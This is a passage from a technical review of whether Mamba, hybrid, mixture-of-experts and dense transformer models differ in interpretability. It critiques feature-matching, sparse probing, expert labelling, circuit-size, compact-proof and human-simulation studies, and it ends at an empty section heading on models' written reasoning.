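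If Mamba and Pythia share features for single tokens, as Wang and colleagues found, some pairs should be active on nearly the same tokens and have an overlap close to 1. But none of the 12,288 features has an overlap above 0.42. This narrow range would be more likely if most features were weakly active on a large share of the text, and a good dictionary should not have many features like that.

A simple test of the threshold would be to shift Mamba's activations by a few thousand tokens relative to Pythia's, so that each feature is active just as often but on the wrong text, and then repeat the search. If 99% of features still passed, the threshold would be useless. Correlation is less vulnerable to this problem, because independent features have a correlation of about zero however often they are active.

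The models and dictionaries are also poorly matched. The transformer, Pythia-70M, has six layers and about half as many parameters as Mamba-130M, but its dictionary is almost three times as large. Nagaraj and colleagues recognise that a larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match. In their most interesting example, a Mamba feature responds to a mix of web addresses, school grades and capital letters, while its partner in Pythia responds only to times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine such things, but its smaller dictionary could also be the cause, since a dictionary with too few entries would combine them too.

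*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer, nearly the opposite of the 99.98% above. It also reports an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23. The paper barely defines these measures, and its autoencoder compresses the activations into fewer dimensions instead of expanding them into a large dictionary. Although the 5% and 99.98% figures seem to address the same question, the gap between them reflects different definitions of a shared feature more than it reflects Mamba's properties.

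### Similarity is not interpretability

Even a reliable measure of how similar two models are would not show which is easier to understand. A network and its exact copy share every feature, but both may be completely opaque. The rotated AlexNet is a less trivial example, since it shares its learned features with the original but its individual neurons score far lower on interpretability.

Similarity between features can save effort. If a Mamba feature correlates strongly with a Pythia feature that someone has already explained, the explanation probably applies to both. Similarity may also indicate whether a single feature is interpretable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consistent each feature's top examples were, and features with a correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. They used these ratings to interpret the correlations, not to compare the two models' averages.

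Wang and colleagues found that simple features occupy a larger proportion of layers in Mamba than in Pythia, with Mamba's first five layers matching mainly Pythia's first two. Since simple features are the easiest to describe, Mamba might get a higher average detection score even if its complex features are no easier to interpret. A fair test would compare the two models' scores layer by layer and include the scores of their untrained versions. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

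The evidence that one architecture is more opaque than another is weaker. Mohan and colleagues call state-space models more opaque because they lack the explicit neurons of a transformer, but dictionaries provide other units to analyze. They also disabled parts of each model that they considered related to factual knowledge and measured how well it then predicted facts. Mamba got much worse on all nine kinds of fact, and they conclude that it concentrates its knowledge in relatively few places. But the transformer got better on seven of the nine. The parts they disabled in the transformer are therefore very unlikely to be the ones that held the facts, so the test was not equivalent for the two models.

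The closest thing to a direct count comes from small models trained on stock-market data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) counted learned features that respond selectively to rising, falling or flat markets. In an earlier version, they found 283 in Mamba and 170 in a transformer, but they withdrew that result because the autoencoders had very different input sizes. When both autoencoders had the same input size, 1,024 dictionary entries and 32 active entries, Mamba's lead widened, with 115 features against the transformer's 20.

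A second control made Mamba's new lead hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues used Mamba's features to classify the state of the market and scored 0.398, where 1 is perfect. An untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier using the raw data scored 0.435. Mamba has more features, but they seem to reflect the input rather than anything the model learned about markets. Roy and colleagues describe the difference as one of spread and claim no advantage for Mamba.

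### Models that contain both

Many recent language models are hybrids, with some attention layers and some recurrent ones. Unlike separate models, hybrids let researchers compare the two kinds of layer within a single network, where both share the same training data and loss. So far, researchers have mainly used them to find out which layers do what.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) ran the same test on twelve models, including hybrids and ordinary transformers. Their prompts are short stories, such as one in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model first has to identify Alice and then look up her location. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of one story into a second story, where Alice is somewhere else. If the model then gave Alice's location from the second story, the copied activations contained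 "Alice". If it gave her location from the first story, they contained the answer. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the location replaces the name.

In all twelve models, the lookup happened in a layer with attention. In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward until an attention layer used it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the recurrent part of a hybrid prepares the query and ordinary attention performs the lookup.

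Kale and colleagues also measured how many attention layers share the work. If layer i contributes a share pᵢ, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ),

which is 2 for two equal contributors. It was 1.7–2.0 in the alternating hybrids and 2.9–8.0 in models with attention in every layer. A researcher tracing this behaviour would have fewer attention layers to examine in a hybrid, which might seem to make it more interpretable. But hybrids have few attention layers to begin with. Using two out of four is 50%, while using six out of 32 is 19%. Once Kale and colleagues allowed for the number available, the order reversed, and the transformers were the more concentrated models.

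It is less clear whether recurrent layers can look things up themselves. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests the hypothesis that they contribute nothing to retrieval. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) supports a sharp division between the two memories. Exact retrieval fell to zero when only the recurrent memory was left, and the model lost its language, persona and tone when only the attention memory was left. Kale and colleagues, however, replaced a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer instead of removing a whole memory. In four of seven hybrids, this moved the answer towards the new fact, multiplying the odds in its favour by 1.3 to 2.7. Both results can be true, because an effect that small may be far too weak to produce the right answer alone. It could also easily disappear when a whole memory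 is deleted, since that puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

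## Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense models

Mixture-of-experts models keep a transformer's attention layers but replace each layer of neurons with a set of experts. Researchers can examine a neuron inside an expert just as they would in a dense model. They can also study a whole expert, or the path of experts that a token takes from layer to layer. Studies from 2026 disagree about which of these units people can understand.

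### Why sparse routing might reduce superposition

A dense model runs every neuron on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes computation most of the time. Superposition avoids this waste by letting rare features share neurons. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its neurons on any given token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes less computation.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, add that routing limits which features can interfere with each other. Suppose a layer represents 100 features. In a dense layer, each feature can interfere with the 99 others. If the layer is instead split into ten experts that represent ten features each, and only one expert runs at a time, each feature can interfere with only nine others.

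Chaudhari and colleagues tested this idea on toy models that compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the mixture models split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure superposition, they counted the features represented per dimension, where a value above 1 means features share dimensions. The dense model scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts rose.

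Part of this trend may come from the measure, which is

(1/k) · Σ pₑ · ‖Wᵉ‖² / m.

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is roughly the number of features that expert e represents, m is the number of dimensions per expert, and k is the number of experts active at once. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability of using expert e and as the expert's average weight in the output. Dividing by k gives a proper average if pₑ is a probability, since the probabilities add up to k, but it makes the score k times too low if pₑ is a weight, since the weights add up to 1. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts had k = 1, 2 and 5, so with the second definition the score would fall from one model to the next even if superposition stayed the same.

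A smaller example with k = 1 avoids this problem. A dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented 8. The dense model therefore represented modestly more features per dimension (1.7 compared with 1.3).

The mixture models had less superposition, but they reconstructed the features less accurately than the dense model in every condition, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Less superposition also does not guarantee that individual neurons are easier to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it doesn't interfere with others, even if its direction runs across several neurons, as in the rotated AlexNet. By that standard, 461 of 1,000 experts in a further set of toy models represented no features monosemantically.

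### Probing the neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for cleaner neurons in real language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones using k-sparse probing, which measures how well k neurons can predict a concept.

Their 58 concepts comprise 16 parts of speech, 20 elements of computer code, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then ranked the neurons in a layer or expert by

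aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

and kept the top k, with k ranging from 1 to 64. A simple classifier learned to predict the concept from these neurons alone, and a quarter of the tokens served as the test set. If one neuron predicts digits as well as 64 do, the model has something like a digit neuron. If the score rises steeply with k, the information is spread over many neurons.

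The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A high score at k = 1 shows that a single neuron can detect the concept, but that neuron may respond to other concepts too. For example, a neuron that responds to both digits and river names would still score well on digits, because few of the 2,500 tokens without digits would be river names.

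Herbst and colleagues matched most pairs of mixture and dense models by active parameters. The mixture models scored higher in all four groups of concepts, and their lead was largest at k = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one of its seven billion parameters on each token, scored higher than both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which are dense. Among the mixture models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

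The paper plots the average F1 scores without printing the values, though the project's code repository includes the probing results as data files. In the comparisons with dense models, the curves lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.0, so the lead can't be much more than 0.2. The averages for mixture models grouped by routing sparsity lie between roughly 0.9 and 1.0.

### How much of the score comes from the router

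Two choices in this design favour the mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They also tried every expert in every layer and kept the best one for each concept, while a dense model had only one candidate per layer.

The filter can raise F1 without any help from the neurons. If a share p of the tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its score is

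F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

For a dense model, half the tokens are examples of the concept, and always answering "yes" scores 0.67. If the router sends an expert mostly digits, so that 90% of its tokens are examples, the same answer scores 0.95. Picking the best expert for each concept tends to select such cases. Herbst and colleagues balanced the two classes before applying the filter and describe no rebalancing afterwards. Always answering "yes" would score about as high with one neuron as with 64, and they interpret that pattern as a sign of monosemantic neurons.

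The number of candidates matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. The table shows how many candidates each model has for one concept at one value of k, calculated from its layers and experts.

| Model | Share of experts active | Probes to choose from | Average tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 |
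| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 5,000 |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 5,000 |

With a quarter of the tokens held back for testing, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 78 test tokens, and a layer in Qwen3-4B has 1,250. If every probe had a long-run accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of the 6,144 expert probes would score about 95% on its test tokens, and the best of the 36 layer probes about 82%. Choosing the best probe on separate data would prevent this inflation, but Herbst and colleagues don't mention doing so.

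Both problems get worse as routing gets sparser, because there are more experts and each receives fewer tokens. They could therefore also produce the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B. (Mixtral is the only model with a quarter of its experts active, so the trend also depends heavily on one model.)

The appendices on probing add two more pairs of models and document the concepts and data, but they don't control for the filter or the number of candidates. The comparison with OLMo-7B does address total size, since OLMoE has about as many total parameters, but it doesn't address the filter or the number of candidates (1,024 against 32).

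Herbst and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that an expert's neurons only process routed tokens. This is reasonable for studying one expert, but in a comparison with dense models it attributes the router's sorting to the neurons. A fairer test would use all 5,000 tokens and count the activations of an expert's neurons as zero whenever the router doesn't select that expert. Probing the dense model on the same subsets of tokens would be another useful control. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that neurons inside experts are cleaner is plausible but unproven.

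A concept can also have a clean neuron in each of many experts. In some cases, dozens of experts in one layer scored within 95% of the best one for the same concept. Finding every verb the model processes might then require combining a neuron from each of them.

### Learned features in a matched pair

Learned features can be used to compare the two kinds of model without finding the best expert. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small dense model and a small mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs both models' activations from one shared set of active entries. Each entry represents a feature and has a direction in each model. If the direction is much longer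 in one model, the feature belongs mainly to that model.

The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belong mainly to the dense model and 910 that belong mainly to the mixture-of-experts model. The researchers conclude that the mixture learns fewer but more specialised features. The counts support "fewer", at least for this crosscoder. "More specialised" is doubtful, because the mixture's own features were active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's were active less often. One would expect the opposite if the mixture's features were more specialised.

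The researchers also required some shared features to have the same direction in both models, although nothing makes the directions match when models are trained separately. They did not examine what any of the features respond to, so the counts are weak evidence of which model is easier to understand.

### Can one sentence describe an expert?

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. A router may select an expert that contributes almost nothing, so they looked for passages in which the expert's output was largest after weighting by the router. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and summarised the expert's role in one sentence. It then judged whether the sentence fitted ten other strong examples for that expert and ten for other experts in the layer.

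Most experts in the tested layers of three models had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks and are suitable units for interpretability.

Researchers tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on newly written prompts. In most prompts written to fit an expert's label, that expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. In prompts written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. OLMoE's router selects eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so being among the top eight means only that the expert was selected, and a random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The labels still help predict when the router selects an expert, but an expert could pass this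 test and have many other functions that its label leaves out.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that individual experts respond to many subjects. They used sparse autoencoders for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router chooses each expert. They then grouped the descriptions of all these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features of an expert with a single subject would fall into one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Experts are thus more coherent than chance, but they can still combine unrelated subjects, as with one expert that responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

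The clusters probably make the experts look somewhat more disordered than they are, because they group features by subject rather than by the processing they need. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, C and web pages has one task, but its features could fall into three clusters. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group inputs that need similar processing. However, preprocessor directives and spices have no obvious task in common.

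They also scored several kinds of description on a harder test. A language model had to predict from the description whether the router had sent any of the highlighted tokens in a passage to the expert. The table shows the average F1.

| Description | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "yes") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.342 | 0.299 |
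| Label made by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Description based on 45 learned features | 0.602 | 0.492 |

The one-sentence labels barely beat always answering "yes" on OLMoE, and 19% of them scored exactly zero. The original scores were above 0.8, but they aren't directly comparable because the two tests differ in several ways. For example, the original test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. In the new test, only 15% of the examples were positive. Suppose a label accepts 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. The same label would have an F1 of 0.80 in the balanced test and 0.55 in the new one.

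The change in balance therefore explains a large part of the drop, but probably not all of it. The new test also used stricter scoring instructions, and ordinary routed passages instead of the strongest examples. A description of a unit's strongest examples can miss most of what the unit does, as in the tests of vision models with less extreme images. For example, one label failed in Herbst and colleagues' own analysis. The abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of an expert's 20 top passages, so the explainer wrote a label about common abbreviations, but the expert also helped to complete words such as "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses.

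The descriptions also become longer as Lasy and colleagues add features, and someone who has to remember dozens of unrelated conditions may not feel that they understand the expert. The results for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b can't be compared fairly either, because OLMoE's dictionaries are smaller and reconstruct its activations better.

These findings contradict Herbst and colleagues' claim that a single label can describe an expert, but not the claim about neurons. An expert could be polysemantic even if each of its neurons is monosemantic, for example if one neuron responds only to preprocessor directives and another only to spices. Lasy and colleagues expect the router to combine unrelated subjects, because these rarely occur together and so interfere little within an expert. The same process that keeps neurons monosemantic could therefore make experts harder to summarise.

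Both teams may also be partly right, because Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when its output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues describe when the router selects it. Scoring the one-sentence labels on examples with large, medium and small outputs would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

### Paths through several layers

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) also reject the single expert as a unit. They propose the path instead, which is the sequence of top-ranked experts that a token is routed to across layers.

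Their argument starts from how routers work. A router multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix R, which has one column per expert, to get a score for each expert. It responds only to the part of h that lies in the space spanned by these columns. The vector therefore splits exactly into two parts at right angles,

h = h_visible + h_blind, with Rᵀ h_blind = 0.

For example, let h be (3, 4, 5) and let the columns for two experts be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The visible part is (3, 4, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to 50 would not change which expert the router selects, but it could change what that expert computes. In a layer with 32 experts, the visible part has at most 32 dimensions, out of thousands in the whole vector.

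Ye and colleagues applied this split to six mixture-of-experts models. In the middle layers, the blind part held most of the information about language, token identity and position. The visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65–75% of the time. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by a different criterion. One layer's choice of expert is coarse, but the choices of several layers together can single out a specific meaning.

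The examples of paths come from fewer models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows visibly different paths depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python code. In layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning share a path. Words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in different languages also share a path.

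To find where this structure comes from, Ye and colleagues clustered the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector separately in each of these nine layers, then grouped tokens that stayed together through all nine. For each method, they drew ten examples from each of 100 groups. Groups based on the visible part contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector. The blind groups were mostly one word repeated, while the visible groups often contained different words with a similar function.

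This is good evidence that the router responds to more than the word itself. It is weaker evidence that paths are easier to understand, because at least 95% of the groups from all three methods passed an automated interpretability check. A group that contains only the word "papers" is trivial to describe, as are many features of random networks. The methods differ in the number of distinct tokens, but that number measures how abstract a group is, not how well a person can understand it.

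Paths also have an advantage because there are so many of them. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, and the researchers collected paths for about ten million tokens. Tokens share a path only if they are routed to the same expert at each of the nine layers, so the tokens on one path are bound to be a narrower group than all the tokens routed to one expert. An auditor could read descriptions of all 1,024 experts in OLMoE but not of every path through them, so a fair evaluation of paths would also include the share of tokens that the interpretable paths cover and the number of paths a person would have to learn.

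## Measuring how hard a behaviour is to explain

The same model can look different depending on whether it is divided into neurons, experts or paths. Another approach starts from a behaviour that two models share, such as choosing the right name in a sentence, and measures how much explanation the behaviour needs in each model. The explanation can be a circuit, a proof or a written text, and its parts don't have to match those of the other model's explanation.

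### A small circuit in a large model

Researchers found the early language-model circuits in small models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. Once the model has worked out which answer is right, it still has to find that answer's letter and write it down.

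Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would achieve, while the largest scored 68%. The task is therefore a good test of whether the techniques work on a large model, but it can't show whether circuits grow with model size, because the smaller models have no such circuit to measure.

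A transformer's score for each possible next token is, apart from a rescaling, the sum of what its attention heads and layers of neurons contribute. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each component directly raised the right letter's score relative to the other three. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 5,200 components if each layer of neurons counts as one. Of these, 45 (less than 1%) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another with a different right letter, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

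The method finds only components that act directly on the output, so the 45 are part of a larger circuit. Earlier components, such as a head in layer 24 that gathers the content of the right answer, supply these 45 with information. Thirteen of the 45 are whole layers of neurons, which the researchers did not break down further.

Finding out what the components do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues studied a group of heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it. They could compress the vectors that determine where these heads attend to three dimensions without harming performance, which suggested a simple feature such as "second item in the list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to combine a general feature for list position with something specific to the usual letters.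 The explanation of what components compute can therefore be incomplete even when only a few are involved.

### The same tasks at different sizes

To test whether circuits grow, researchers need tasks that small models can do too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used four such tasks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was the name task in its usual form, where the model must continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two involved pronouns and verb endings.

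Their nodes were attention heads and layers of neurons, and their edges were the connections between nodes. A program estimated how much each edge mattered, then searched for the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried activations from a misleading prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. Tigges and colleagues repeated this at 154 points during training.

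Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was 0.90 for the year task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, and 0.60 for pronouns. However, Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the one for the year task does.

A correlation also doesn't show how fast the circuits grow. Pythia-70M has 54 nodes (attention heads and MLP layers), and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, about 20 times as many. If the circuit for a task grew from 15 nodes in the smaller model to 100 in the larger one, it would be more than six times as large but would take up 9% of the model instead of 28%.

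The number of nodes may also be a poor measure of how much a person has to learn. In the name task, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name or suppresses the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repetition. If a larger model has ten heads that copy names where a smaller one has two, its circuit has more nodes but hardly needs a longer explanation.

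The algorithm was also stable during training, although the heads that carried it out changed. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. A list of heads can therefore go out of date even if the description of the algorithm stays correct. The sets of nodes tended to be more stable in larger models, which makes explanations of those models slightly easier to reuse.

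These results are encouraging for studying large models through small ones, but the choice of tasks limits how widely they apply. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for small models, and all but the weakest model performed about equally well. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends. Researchers have only partly explained the circuit Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions, a behaviour that appears only in large models.

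More recent counts do not settle the question. Kale and colleagues (2026) counted the attention layers involved in a lookup in hybrid models, but they compared architectures rather than model sizes. Researchers also count edges in weight-sparse models, whose training is meant to keep circuits small. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed scalability and evaluating explanations among the field's open problems.

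### What counts as a node or an edge

Circuit sizes are comparable only if researchers define nodes in the same way. Suppose two heads feed a layer of neurons, which feeds the output. If the layer is one node, the circuit has three edges. If each neuron is a node and 40 of them matter, the circuit has 120 edges, 80 from the heads to the neurons and 40 from the neurons to the output. Lieberum and colleagues warn that treating a layer of neurons as one node hides how many neurons are involved, and they recommend using neurons or groups of neurons as nodes in future work. They also counted a head separately at each token position, so the same head could be several nodes. The problem is worse between architectures. In the Mamba circuits, for example, a whole layer counts as one component.

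The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers ablate, or disable, the parts outside it. They may set activations to zero, replace them with an average, or copy them from another prompt. Suppose a head adds the same signal, "answer with a letter", to every multiple-choice question. Setting its activation to zero could ruin the answer, in which case the head would count as part of the circuit. Copying its activation from another multiple-choice question would change nothing, so the head would be left out. Lieberum and colleagues used copied activations because they wanted to know how the model picks the right letter, rather than how it comes to answer with a letter.

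Models can also compensate for a disabled attention head by using another in its place, so a head may seem unimportant even though the model normally relies on it. If larger models have more of these backups, disabling one component at a time could underestimate the size of their circuits more than it does for smaller models.

Finally, circuit size depends on the performance threshold. If one component provides half of an effect, another provides 30%, and 20 more provide 1% each, two components are enough to reach 80%, but reaching 95% takes 17. A large model with many minor contributors could have a smaller circuit than a small model at one threshold and a larger circuit at another. A plot of performance against circuit size would show this, unlike a single count.

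### Proof length

A proof also measures how much explanation a behaviour takes, without requiring anyone to decide which components belong to a circuit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved that small transformers reach at least a certain accuracy. Proofs based on a better understanding of the model needed fewer calculations.

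Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and no layers of neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92%, and they all work in about the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

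One can prove a model's accuracy without knowing any of this by trying all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. For these models, a shorter proof uses their structure to show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the model is right on (3, 3, 40, 5), (17, 17, 40, 5) and the other relevant sequences, it must also be right on (3, 17, 40, 5). There are only about 64³, or 262,000, combinations of three numbers.

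Even shorter proofs also use the description of what the head does. For instance, attention hardly depends on the last number, so the proof can treat many cases together. But the proof must use a worst-case bound for anything left unexplained.

The table shows averages over the 151 models. Gross and colleagues measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee.

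| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of up to three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the description of the head | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The "mean+diff" trick shows how understanding a model can improve a guarantee about it. Suppose a model's margin of safety is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on a number y. If y is 0, f is 10 and g is 0. If y is 1, f is 0 and g is 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it combines worst cases that need different values of y. But g may also depend on another number, z, and someone who has studied the model may know that this dependence is weak. They can then average g over z and move this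 average from g into f before finding the minimums. In the example, f becomes 10 for both values of y, nothing remains of g, and the guarantee rises to 10.

Proofs provide a common scale because arithmetic operations mean the same thing in any architecture. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade causal accounts of a model's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced those accounts. One could compare two models by fixing the guaranteed accuracy and comparing proof lengths, or by fixing the length and comparing guarantees. Gross and colleagues took the second approach with their 151 models and found that those whose attention was closer to the simple description tended to get better guarantees. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees.

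However, these models differ only in their random starting weights, and the method is difficult to extend to larger models. Trying every input was barely feasible with four numbers, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct output, which exists for the largest of four numbers but not for a helpful answer.

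The most serious obstacle is noise, the small parts of a model that have no apparent structure. The errors it introduces largely cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can explain why they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. This happened within a single layer, and in a deep network the errors could grow with every layer. The guarantee for a large model might then be useless even if people understood nearly everything important about the model. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for typical cases instead of the worst case might help.

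A short proof also may not be an explanation a person can follow. The shorter proofs in the table still take about two million operations, even though the idea behind them, that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, fits in one sentence.

### Predicting a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people can carry out a model's calculation themselves. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network. Participants saw the trees as diagrams and worked through the other models on a worksheet, one multiplication at a time.

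Participants first worked out whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" for a given input. One of the input's values then changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer without redoing the calculation on the worksheet. The inputs were chosen so that guessing would be right half the time on each question.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
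| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with decision trees and worst with neural networks, though the difference between logistic regression and neural networks on the original input was not significant. On the changed input, their score for neural networks was indistinguishable from guessing. Many could follow the steps but could not predict the effect of a small change, and predicting that effect is closer to what most people mean by understanding a model.

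Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work for other kinds of model, so they counted the operations a program performs when it runs the model on an input. In one decision tree, an input that passed five branches took 17 operations, and one that passed ten took 32. Across the study, participants tended to be slower and less accurate when there were more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network.

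However, the link with accuracy was clear only for decision trees, not within logistic regression or within neural networks. All the neural networks needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so their lower scores could come from the number of operations or from the type of model. Slack and colleagues cite earlier experiments with 900 participants in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate. Operation counts therefore seem to predict effort better than they predict mistakes.

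Operation counts also aren't quite comparable between models. The program uses three operations at each branch of a tree, but two of them are bookkeeping that a person reading the diagram can skip. In a logistic regression, many of the operations are multiplications that a person has to do. So seventeen operations can mean five easy comparisons in one model and a lot of arithmetic in another.

People consistently failed to step through the calculations of the largest neural networks in the study, and Slack and colleagues suggest that the limit may be around 100 operations. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token. Nobody could step through that calculation, or one a thousand times smaller, so this test can't rank modern language models.

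### How much an explanation helps

People may still be able to predict a large model if they have a good explanation of it. The utility of an explanation is

U = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share of correct predictions without it).

This measure needs only the model's inputs and outputs, an explanation in any form, and people who use the explanation to predict the outputs from the inputs. It can therefore compare a circuit diagram for a transformer with a written description of a Mamba model.

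Subtracting the baseline matters because people can often predict a model without understanding it. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, anyone who knows the answers can predict what it will say. But subtraction puts such a model at a disadvantage, because an explanation can't improve people's predictions as much when the baseline is already high, as it was for ResNet-50.

A fair test would use cases where both models are about equally hard to predict without an explanation, including some where the models make mistakes. It should also give a control group an equally long explanation of a different behaviour, since people may try harder when they have something to read. Even then, a low utility score may reflect a poor explanation rather than an opaque model. The best available remedy is to spend the same effort explaining both models and report that effort with the score.

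### Reading a model's written reasoning

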